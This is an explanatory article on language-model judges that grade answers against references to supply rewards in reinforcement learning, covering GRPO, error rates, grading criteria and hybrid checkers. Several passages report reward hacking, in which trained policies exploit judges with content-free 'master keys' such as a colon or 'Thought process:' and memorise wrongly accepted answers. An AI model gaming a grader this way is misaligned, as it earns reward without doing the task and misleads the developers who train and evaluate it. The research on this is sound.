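# Language models as judges of whether a free-form answer or end state matches a reference

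## What an equivalence judge does in reinforcement learning

An equivalence judge is a language model that decides whether a response means the same as a reference, usually a short answer known in advance to be correct. Developers use such judges in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that earned high rewards. When the judge's verdict supplies the reward, what the judge counts as equivalent affects what the policy learns.

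Programs can also compare a response with a reference, and in mathematics they usually do, but they can reject correct answers that differ from the reference only in form. In a trigonometry problem from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the reference is π/4 and the model answered 45°, which is the same angle in degrees. A rule-based checker, which compares answers using string, symbolic or numeric rules, rejected the answer. A small reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, acting as judge, converted 45° to radians and accepted it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the reference is the fraction 448/15625, and an exact-match rule rejects the equal decimal 0.028672.

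### From a verdict to a reward

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function of three texts:

J(question, reference, response) → YES or NO

A YES from the judge becomes a reward of 1, and a NO becomes a reward of 0. The judge only has to compare two answers, which should be easier than solving the problem, and that expectation is much of the reason for using a language model here.

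A few lines of instruction turn a general-purpose model into such a function. The shorter of the two prompts that Huang and colleagues used contains the reference and the answer taken from the response. It instructs the judge to reply with a boxed 1 if the two are mathematically equivalent, and a boxed 0 if they are not or if the answer is nonsense, such as a random string. A program then reads the digit.

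Implementations differ in what they pass to the judge. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the question as optional, and Huang and colleagues left it out for judges without special training, to keep them from overthinking. The response can be the whole text, including the reasoning, or only the final answer extracted by a program; the definition in *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows both. Some judges also use more than two labels. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third, Invalid, for responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. Any extra label must be converted to a number before it can be used in training. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the grading prompt of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, which separates wrong answers from non-answers such as "I don't know". The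 grade for a correct answer is converted to 1 and the other two to 0.

### From a reward to a changed policy

Training on these rewards repeats a short cycle:

1. The trainer draws a batch of questions, each with its reference.
2. The policy writes several responses to every question.
3. The judge compares each response with the reference and returns 1 or 0.
4. An optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that the better-rewarded responses become more likely and the others less likely.

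The updated policy answers the next batch of questions. In Huang and colleagues' runs, each batch held 1,024 questions with eight responses each, so each step required 8,192 verdicts. The reference affects the update only through these verdicts. If the judge returns a 1 for a wrong response, nothing later in the cycle corrects it.

Much of the research on equivalence judges trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each response against the others that the policy wrote for the same question:

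advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and the judge accepts two, which get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each accepted response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

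| Accepted, of eight | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When every response in a group gets the same grade, the policy learns nothing from that group, because no response scores above or below the mean. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. If the responses in a group are in fact all right or all wrong, only a grading error can produce a reward signal.

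In the second row of the table, all eight responses are wrong and the judge accepts one of them. That response receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight and about one and a half times what each correct response gets when two of eight succeed. It is also the only response with a positive advantage. Bay and Yearick show that the total update for a question scales with the standard deviation, so this question counts for somewhat less overall than one with two successes (0.33 against 0.43).

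Part of this effect comes from the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. The lone wrong response would then receive 0.875 and the correct ones in the two-of-eight group would receive 0.75, a much smaller difference.

### Counting the judge's errors

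To measure a judge, researchers collect responses, have people label each one as correct or wrong, and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. The following counts are invented for illustration.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 368 | 32 | 400 |
| Wrong response | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 398 | 602 | 1,000 |

The 30 accepted wrong responses are false positives and the 32 rejected correct ones are false negatives. Three rates follow:

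- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts: 30 of 600, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of correct responses that it accepts: 368 of 400, or 92%.
- Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct: 368 of 398, or 92.5%.

Precision depends on the policy as well as on the judge. If the policy answers only 100 of 1,000 harder questions correctly, the same judge will accept 92 correct responses and 45 wrong ones. Its precision falls to 67%, although its FPR and recall are unchanged. Precision measured on a balanced test set may therefore overstate the judge's precision when it grades a weak policy on hard questions.

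Published false positive figures may also be shares of all responses, not just incorrect ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* counts 168 false positives and 81 false negatives for a language-model judge on 500 mathematics responses, and reports the false positives as 33.6%, a share of all 500. The 81 false negatives were correct responses, so at most 419 responses were incorrect, and the FPR in the sense used here was at least 40%.

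Cohen's kappa condenses the table into one number, the agreement between judge and people beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the judge and people agree on 938 of 1,000 responses, or 93.8%. Given their totals, they would agree by chance on 52.0% (0.398 × 0.4 for joint acceptance plus 0.602 × 0.6 for joint rejection). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.87. The correction matters when one label dominates. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains a tool-using agent on a judge's verdicts, reports that the judge agreed with human labels of answer quality on 89 of 100 trajectories. If people had approved 89 of those trajectories, a judge that accepted everything would have had the same agreement rate but a kappa of zero.

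High kappa values are common on ordinary responses. Huang and colleagues measured 0.93 between GPT-4o and human annotators, and Zhao and colleagues measured 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also a 2024 model. Yet Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also accepted, on average, 67% of "master keys", which are content-free responses such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". Kappa measures agreement only on the sampled responses, and a policy in training can produce responses unlike them.

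### What training adds to a false positive

In the invented table, a benchmark would report an accuracy of 39.8% when the true accuracy is 40.0%. The judge is good enough for a one-off evaluation because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. They do not cancel this way in training, where each of the 30 wrong responses the judge accepted can earn a positive advantage, which makes the policy slightly more likely to produce that response again.

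Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, isolated this effect with a grader whose errors had no pattern. They trained two models of 7–8 billion parameters with GRPO on 750 factual questions. The grader accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash (a fixed scrambling) of the question and answer fell within 35% of the possible values, so it would accept about 35% of an untrained model's wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions. The models had found accepted wrong answers by sampling and learned to repeat them. On new questions, the grader accepted only 35–36% of wrong answers, the rate expected by chance, because the models had memorised accepted answers one question at a time.

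Errors that depend on the form of a response have a different effect. When the grader favoured long answers, the models also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This is some reason to worry more about mistakes that a single string, length or layout can trigger on any question than about a judge's scattered mistakes. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the policy had collapsed to writing short openers such as "Solution", which the judge consistently rewarded.

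### Judging with and without a reference

Liu and colleagues call the comparison with a known answer objective judgment. In what they call subjective judgment, there is typically no known answer, and a model scores a response, or picks the better of two, for qualities such as usefulness, harmlessness or creativity. A third arrangement resembles objective judgment but has no reference. In a baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), a frozen copy of the policy is given the question, the evidence and a proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. If it outputs "Yes", the reward is 1. Its prompt differs from an equivalence judge's by little more than the missing reference line, but the judge has to determine the correct answer itself.

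Yue and Vance used Qwen3.5-9B as the judge both with and without the reference. Their models could also answer "I don't know" for a reward of 0.5, and were scored from 0 to 100, where a model that always abstains gets 50. Without the reference and at its default threshold, the judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Training with that setup raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on new questions from one dataset only from 80.7 to 81.7, compared with 85.9 when the judge had the reference.

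A stricter reference-free judge, which accepted only 35% of answers, lowered the score to 69.0. It had rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then refused to name 98% of the capitals of this kind that it had known before training. When the judge's prompt included the reference, the model refused none. Wrong rejections can therefore also spread to other questions if they share a topic.

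However, the benefit of a reference varies. Yue and Vance scored 82.9 with no judge and no labels, by rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier samples. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a gain of 4.65 points on the MATH500 benchmark from a reference-free reward, but that reward did worse than the answer key on problems the untrained policy mostly failed. On this evidence, a reference helps most with questions that are hard for the policy, which are the ones a developer would most like it to learn from.

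A judge can also assess the end state that an agent, a model that acts through tools, leaves behind. This state may contradict the agent's reply, as when the agent says "Your booking is cancelled" but the booking is still in the database. The judge receives a description of the end state instead of the response, and its reference is a list of correct actions or the state that should result. The verdict becomes a reward, as it does for an answer.

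### From exact match to judges as reward

Comparing answers with references began as an evaluation problem. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) reported that question answering research still relied almost exclusively on exact match and token F1, a measure of shared words. The paper defined answer equivalence as a separate task and released a dataset and a trained model for it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics at first used rule-based checkers, as in DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. During that year, several groups replaced these checkers with language models, partly to cover subjects whose answers cannot be reduced to a number or formula; Zhao and colleagues cite work by Su and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and ByteDance's Seed team. The study of master keys by Zhao and colleagues and the comparison of checkers by Huang and colleagues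 also date from 2025, so evidence that policies could exploit these judges appeared at almost the same time as groups began using them.

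## Deciding what counts as the same answer

Two judges can grade the same response differently without either making a mistake if they apply different rules for what counts as the same answer. SimpleQA has at least three published grading prompts: the original in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a revision in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), and a much shorter one in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's parameters. All three sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but they differ on how to grade the cases below.

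| Response | 2024 prompt | 2025 prompt | 2026 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,333 volunteers, where the reference is 8,282 | Incorrect | Correct | No rule for numbers |
| Three guesses at the names of Obama's children, one of them right, with no choice between them | Incorrect | Not attempted | No rule for lists of guesses |
| The right answer plus a false statement about something else | Correct, unless hedged | Correct | Incorrect |

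A developer who tells a judge only to check whether two answers are "equivalent" leaves all of these decisions to the judge.

### Units, notation and numbers

"3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same duration, so either should pass if the question is how long something lasted. If the question is "How many minutes?", "3 hours" gives the right duration in the wrong unit, and the criterion has to specify whether that is acceptable. A bare "180" is fine because the question supplies the unit, which also makes a bare "3" wrong.

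Liu and colleagues accept converted units and rearranged formulas by default. For example, they count √8 as correct when the reference is 2√2. But if the question asks for a simplified expression or a particular format, an answer of equal value can still be wrong.

Numbers also need a tolerance. Wei and colleagues' prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is 120k, answers of 115k and 124k pass and 113k fails, a tolerance of about 4%. If the reference is 8,282, only 8,282 passes. The strictness therefore depends on how many digits the reference's writer happened to include. Another example in the prompt contradicts the rule by counting 1.75 as correct when the reference is 1.73 m.

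Haas and colleagues dropped this rule and wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference, so that 8,282 became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". They required an exact match for counts up to 50 and for inherently exact quantities, and allowed an error of about 1% for most values up to 10,000 and about 5% above that. With the new ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

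The ranges can be too generous. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference is 2,111,578. The old prompt rejected an answer that was off by 46, which seems harsh, but the new range accepts answers that are off by 105,000.

A third option is to round answers to a fixed number of decimal places. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses the official grading prompt for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems. The prompt allows rounding to one decimal place, so 6.69 matches 6.7. Read literally, this rule also lets 0.01 match 0.04, because both round to 0.0. A percentage tolerance is safer when answers differ widely in size.

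### Detail and extra content

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, by Bulian, Buck and colleagues, has the most careful published definition. A response can stand in for the reference if it meets two conditions, both of which depend on the question and the passage that contains the answer:

1. It contains at least the relevant information in the reference.
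2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

One of their questions asks what is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the response "rain" fails the first condition because it omits "infrequent". Another question asks why Warsaw has so many plant species, and the reference is "location". A response that places Warsaw on the border of several large floral regions passes because it improves on the reference.

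The question determines how much detail an answer needs. In both long SimpleQA prompts, "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city. Judges can be stricter than people about detail. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, found that a judge rejected 15% of the answers that people had accepted (10.8% of all answers), including some that were consistent with the reference but less specific.

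A response may also contain more than the reference. One SimpleQA question asks who governed Assam from February to May 1949, and the reference is Sri Prakasa. A model named him and added that he served until May 1950. If that date is false, the response is still correct under Haas and colleagues' prompt, where additions matter only if they contradict the reference, but incorrect under the prompt in *Cortex*, where any false claim makes a response incorrect. The stricter rule is harder to apply because the reference contains nothing about 1950, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

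Under the lenient rule, training doesn't penalize the policy for adding false details to a right answer. Similarly, a small classifier that Bulian and colleagues trained on human labels generally accepted answers with more specific details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, even though a model may have made them up. Still, a judge that only has to look for contradictions with the reference is likely to be more consistent, and a developer can check the added details separately.

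### Hedging, several parts and refusals

Both long SimpleQA prompts accept an answer that expresses doubt but settles on the right names. But Wei and colleagues count a list of guesses as incorrect, while Haas and colleagues count it as not attempted unless the response commits to one candidate, so that a model gains nothing by listing possibilities. This works as long as "incorrect" and "not attempted" earn the same reward. Yue and Vance gave a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know". If unresolved lists also counted as not attempted under that scheme, a policy could earn half the reward by listing guesses, so "incorrect" would be the safer label.

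A model may also change its answer partway through. Liu and colleagues grade the final answer, so they mark a response correct if the model fixes an earlier wrong answer and incorrect if it abandons an earlier right one.

Where a question has several parts, the usual rule is that all of them must be right. "Malia" is incorrect if the reference is "Malia and Sasha", even though it contradicts nothing, presumably because a bare name reads as the complete answer. A response that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other daughter counts as not attempted. Order can matter too: in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model sorted 17 words alphabetically but swapped "ocean" and "octennial", and the whole answer is incorrect. (Partial credit requires splitting the reference into criteria that the judge checks separately.)

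The label for a refusal matters less than the reward attached to it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns a, a wrong answer costs p, and the policy's answer has probability q of being correct. Answering then pays on average if

q > (a + p) ÷ (1 + p)

With a and p both zero, the policy should always guess. With Yue and Vance's 0.5 for abstaining and no penalty, it should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues suggest penalizing wrong answers, and their example of a nine-point penalty raises the threshold to 90%. Epoch AI tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and reports the plain share of correct answers on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, whereas Haas and colleagues use a score that also accounts for how often a model is right when it answers.

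### Why the result is not an equivalence relation

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is reflexive (everything matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A), and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). A grading criterion is usually neither symmetric nor transitive.

Matching within a tolerance is not transitive. At 1%, a response of 101 matches a reference of 100, and 102 matches 101, but 102 does not match 100. If the tolerance is a percentage of the reference, matching is not symmetric either, because 99 is within 1% of 100 but 100 is just outside 1% of 99. Rounding both numbers before comparing them restores both properties but separates some close values arbitrarily. When rounded to the nearest ten thousand, 115k and 124k match although they are 9k apart, while 124k and 126k do not match although they are only 2k apart. No matching rule avoids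 this trade-off on a continuous scale, because if all sufficiently close values matched and matching were transitive, every number would match every other.

Allowing a margin of error does no harm when the judge compares one response with one accurate reference, but it can let wrong answers through when the reference is itself approximate. If the true value is 100 and the dataset records it as 101, a judge that allows a difference of 1 will accept 102, which it would have rejected against the true value. The accepted range also widens if a developer adds accepted responses to the list of references, because the judge then applies the margin to each of them. It is better to set the range once, around the best available value.

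Symmetry also fails when one answer is more detailed than the other. "24 June 1896" is a good answer to a question that asks for a year, because it entails "1896", but "1896" is not enough if the question asks for a date. Bulian and colleagues made their definition one-way for this reason. Their classifier agreed with human labels on 89.7% of test pairs, compared with 84.6% for a symmetrised version.

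Some criteria use entailment more or less directly. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the reference. This is too loose on its own, because an answer can imply the reference and still be wrong. In a football question used by Wei and colleagues, the only correct scorer is Wout Weghorst. The answer "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" implies that Weghorst scored, but it is wrong because it also names van Dijk. Bulian and colleagues' second condition, on misleading additions, excludes such answers.

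Whether two answers match can also depend on the question. 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, but if the question asks for the arc length of a quarter circle with radius 1, only 0.5π is correct, because 90° is not a length. In Bulian and colleagues' data, "secondary school" matches "secondary school teachers" only because the question asks what type of teachers are retiring. They also note that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are the same answer only in June 2022. Such cases were uncommon in their data, where giving their classifier the question as well as the two answers raised its accuracy only from 89.3% to 90.7%.

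### When the reference is at fault

A careful criterion does not help if the reference is wrong. After two people had agreed on the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Wei and colleagues gave the questions to a third person. The grader rejected 56 of this person's answers. On inspection, 15 rejections were due to the grader's mistakes, 13 to the third person's mistakes, and 28 to a problem with the question or its reference. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is defective.

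The most common defects were of three kinds. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether the distance between two cities meant driving or flying. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as they do on the date Nixon retired from the naval reserve. Others had more than one right answer. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

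The share can be higher among hard questions. When Haas and colleagues compared sources for 1,218 SimpleQA questions, they removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources did not agree closely enough. They had already favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a wrong reference makes a question look hard. A developer who selects difficult problems for training may get a larger share of defective ones for the same reason.

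Judge prompts usually include an instruction to trust the reference. Liu and colleagues' basic prompt, for example, includes the line "THE STANDARD ANSWER IS ALWAYS CORRECT". This instruction keeps the judge from solving the problem itself, but a judge that follows it will also reject correct answers when the reference is wrong. If one response in a GRPO group makes the same mistake as the reference and the rest are right, training reinforces only the mistaken one.

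Incomplete references cause a similar problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges' scores does not help, because the judges make the same error.

There are three main remedies:

- Several references. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, added alternative answers to three question-answering datasets, and exact-match scores rose on all of them. A judge needs the extra references less than a word-overlap measure does. For three systems that Bulian and colleagues tested, going from one reference to all available ones (three on average) added about 7.5 points under token F1 and about 4 under their classifier. The criterion must also state whether one listed answer is enough or the question requires all of them.
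- A description of the acceptable answers, such as Haas and colleagues' numeric ranges. A range covers answers that nobody could list, but somebody has to choose it for every question.
- Removing the item. This is the only safe choice when sources conflict and nobody can settle the matter, but it shrinks the dataset and may remove hard questions that were in fact sound.

The Rolls-Royce question needs a second reference, and the distance question needs clearer wording more than a new answer. Removing the Nixon question seems best. Liu and colleagues label a response invalid if its reference is cut off or doesn't answer every part of the question. This rule catches defects a judge can detect, but it misses a reference that is complete and plausible but false.

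### How far people agree

Human labels are the usual standard for testing a judge, so it matters how often people agree with each other. Besides Bulian and colleagues and *Beyond Case Law*, three recent papers measured this agreement. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) had two people label 400 short answers, and *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared human raters on longer responses. *BLUEX v2* (2026) measured agreement on each grading criterion for answers to Brazilian university entrance exams.

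| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues | Short answers that did not match the reference exactly | 92% | 0.84 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | Short answers from five datasets | – | 0.95 (kappa) |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* | Model responses, some of them verbose | 95.7% | 0.92 (kappa) |
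| *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers | – | 0.88 (kappa) |
| *BLUEX v2* | Exam answers, by criterion | 94.5% | 0.82 (kappa) |

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, as kappa does. The figures are not directly comparable, because the material differs in difficulty. Bulian and colleagues left out exact matches, which everybody would have accepted, and this probably lowered their figure. In the study of 400 short answers, kappa was at least 0.95 on mathematics but 0.85 on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine several facts. The study attributes the lower figure to ambiguous references, because its language-model grader agreed with one of the two annotators at 0.97. But that annotator and the grader may just have happened to decide the same way on cases the criterion didn't cover.

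Disagreement between people limits how often a judge can agree with them. If two people disagree on 5.5% of binary verdicts, as in *BLUEX v2*, a judge must contradict one of them on each of those verdicts, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 97.25%. The actual average was 88.25%, nine points lower. In the 2025 study, the limit was about 97.9% and GPT-4o averaged 88.1%. Most of the disagreement between these judges and people is therefore the judges' own error, and a clearer criterion might remove some of it.

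The wording of the question also affects human raters. Bulian and colleagues first asked whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, which often confused their raters. A longer question that spelled out which differences mattered worked better, and they deliberately left the word "equivalence" out of the task. Haas and colleagues found gaps in their prompt with less effort, by grading each response ten times with a lot of randomness and reading the ones whose grades varied most. Many of these involved approximate numbers, extra information or partial refusals.

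### A criterion applied to six answers

The following criterion, written for illustration, combines these decisions. It has four labels. Correct earns 1, Incorrect and Not attempted earn 0, and the trainer drops any question labelled Defective.

1. Grade the final answer in light of the question, and assume that the reference is true.
2. Accept any unit or notation that gives the same value, unless the question asks for a particular one.
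3. Accept a number within the range in the reference. If there is no range, require the exact value.
4. Require every part that the question asks for, in at least the detail it asks for.
5. Ignore additions unless they contradict the reference.
6. Ignore expressions of doubt if the response settles on one answer. If it offers several and does not choose, return Incorrect.
7. Return Not attempted if the response openly declines to answer all or part of the question and contradicts nothing in the reference.
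8. Return Defective if the reference breaks off or lacks a part that the question asks for.

Suppose the question is "How long did the test flight last, and in which city did it end?" and the reference is "3 hours (accept 175 to 185 minutes); Toulouse, France".

| Candidate answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "180 minutes, ending in Toulouse." | Correct | Same duration; the question does not ask for the country (rules 2 and 4) |
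| "3.2 hours, ending in Toulouse." | Incorrect | 192 minutes is outside the range (rule 3) |
| "Three hours, somewhere in southern France." | Incorrect | The question asks for a city (rule 4) |
| "I think 3 hours and Toulouse, but I may be wrong. There were two pilots." | Correct | It settles on one answer, and the pilots do not contradict the reference (rules 5 and 6) |
| "Three hours, in Toulouse or Bordeaux." | Incorrect | It does not choose (rule 6) |
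| "Three hours. I don't know where it ended." | Not attempted | It openly leaves out one part (rule 7) |

Under Haas and colleagues' prompt, "somewhere in southern France" and "Toulouse or Bordeaux" would probably count as not attempted. This makes no difference with the rewards used here, but if abstaining earned 0.5, both answers would also earn 0.5.

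## Choosing between rules, a model and both

A developer has to apply the criterion to thousands of responses per training step. Rules take almost no compute and always return the same verdict for the same response, whereas a judge model takes more compute but usually rejects fewer correct answers. The developer can also run the rules first and use the judge only on the responses they reject.

### How a rule-based checker reaches a verdict

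A checker for mathematics typically works in three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the response, usually from a box that the prompt tells the policy to put it in.
2. It parses the answer, turning typeset notation (normally LaTeX) into a mathematical expression.
3. It compares this expression with the reference, either numerically or symbolically. A symbolic comparison can subtract one from the other and simplify. If the result is zero, the two are equal.

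If the reference is 2√2 and the response is √8, a plain string comparison fails, but a checker that subtracts one from the other gets zero and accepts the response. Not every checker does this. Of the three popular checkers that Huang and colleagues compared, the one that comes with VERL, a reinforcement learning library, mostly matches strings, while Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify parse LaTeX.

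Each step can go wrong. If the policy doesn't put its answer in a box, the first step may find nothing. One of Huang and colleagues' examples asks how many intersection points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon have. The reference is C with a subscript n and a superscript 4, a notation for the number of ways to choose four corners out of n. The policy wrote the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, and the rules rejected it. A parser that doesn't support the notation can't match the two expressions. π/4 and 45° may both parse, but comparing them requires knowing that the question is about an angle.

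A judge needs no hand-written rule for either case, but it can reject more correct responses than rules do. When Huang and colleagues used a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters on its own, it accepted only 72–78% of correct responses, depending on the dataset, while the rule-based Math-Verify accepted 88–95%. The small model tended to reason at unnecessary length about easy comparisons.

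### How many correct answers the rules reject

To measure this, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 responses, two per question, from four models. GPT-4o labelled the responses. They also tested the checkers on WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers physics and finance. The table gives recall on responses from the strongest of the four models, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters.

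| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision on the mathematics datasets was almost always above 99% and never below 98.8%, so an answer that passes the rules is very likely correct. The paper's headline recall figures, an average of 86% and a low of 78% on Skywork-OR1, match the VERL row. The two checkers that parse LaTeX average 92–93% recall on mathematics, so a developer who still matches strings can recover about half of the correct answers that string matching rejects by switching to one of them, without using a model. Outside mathematics, switching is not enough, because even Qwen-Math rejected 42% of the correct answers.

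Recall also fell as the responding model got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on the two DeepSeek-R1 models and was noticeably higher on the two weaker Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only the stronger models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules misjudge. If so, as a policy improves during training, the rules will reject a growing share of its new correct answers. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so applying the trend to current policies is an extrapolation, but the explanation isn't specific to older models.

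### Giving rejected answers a second look

A hybrid checker accepts whatever the rules accept and passes the rest to a model judge. Its recall can't be lower than that of the rules alone, but it adds the judge's false positives to the few that the rules produce.

Suppose a policy has written 5,000 correct responses. Rules with 86% recall accept 4,300 and reject 700. Huang and colleagues tested judges on responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, so their results give an estimate of how a judge would handle the responses that rules reject. Two of the judges below, xVerify-3B and General-Verifier, had special training. xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, while General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reasons first.

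| Judge for the second look | Recall on leftovers | Precision on leftovers | Recovered, of 700 | Wrong responses admitted | Recall of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, no special training | 49% | 68% | 343 | 161 | 92.9% |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 90% | 546 | 61 | 96.9% |
| General-Verifier | 86% | 90% | 602 | 67 | 98.0% |

If the 343 correct acceptances are 68% of all acceptances, the other 32% come to 161 incorrect ones. The recovery figures may be too low for this example, because the 86% is for the string-matching checker, and the answers it rejects are probably easier than those Math-Verify fails on.

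The number of wrong admissions also depends on how often the policy is wrong. In Huang and colleagues' sample, a judge that guessed at random had a precision of 17%, so about 17% of the leftovers were correct. At that share, the 700 rejected correct responses come with about 3,400 wrong ones, and 161 admissions correspond to an FPR of 4.7%. Now suppose a weaker policy produced 15,000 wrong responses along with the 5,000 correct ones. The untrained judge would still recover 343 but admit about 700, twice as many. General-Verifier, with an FPR of about 2%, would recover 602 and admit about 290. In general, with C correct and W wrong responses,

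recovered = C × (1 − recall of the rules) × recall of the judge on leftovers

admitted = W × FPR of the judge on leftovers

The second formula ignores the rare wrong responses that the rules accept themselves.

In Huang and colleagues' training runs, adding a model as a second check after the rules was worthwhile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, once with Math-Verify alone and once with Math-Verify followed by the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with the rules and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. More than a third of the 2.3-point difference comes from AIME24, which has only 30 problems and where the hybrid scored 20.4 against 15.3 for the rules. On OlympiadBench the difference was 0.3 points. Each figure comes from a run's best checkpoint, so some of the gain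 could be luck. But hybrids with General-Verifier also beat the rules on two other training sets, by 1.9 points on Skywork-OR1 and by 3.6 on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules had missed the most correct answers.

A judge with better test scores did not guarantee a better policy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small DeepSeek-R1 model for judging, which raised its recall on leftovers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. However, the policy trained with this judge reached only 55.6 because it learned to exploit the judge.

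### Judge accuracy on current benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2025 have confusingly similar names. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) published VerifyBench, which covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning. Li and colleagues published a different benchmark, also called VerifyBench, which covers mathematics and three natural sciences. Liu and colleagues published VerifierBench together with CompassVerifier, a family of trained judges.

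The benchmark by Yan and colleagues is the most useful for choosing a checker because it separates answer types. It has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. A companion set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five general-purpose models split three to two. People labelled both sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | All types | Hard set |
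|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
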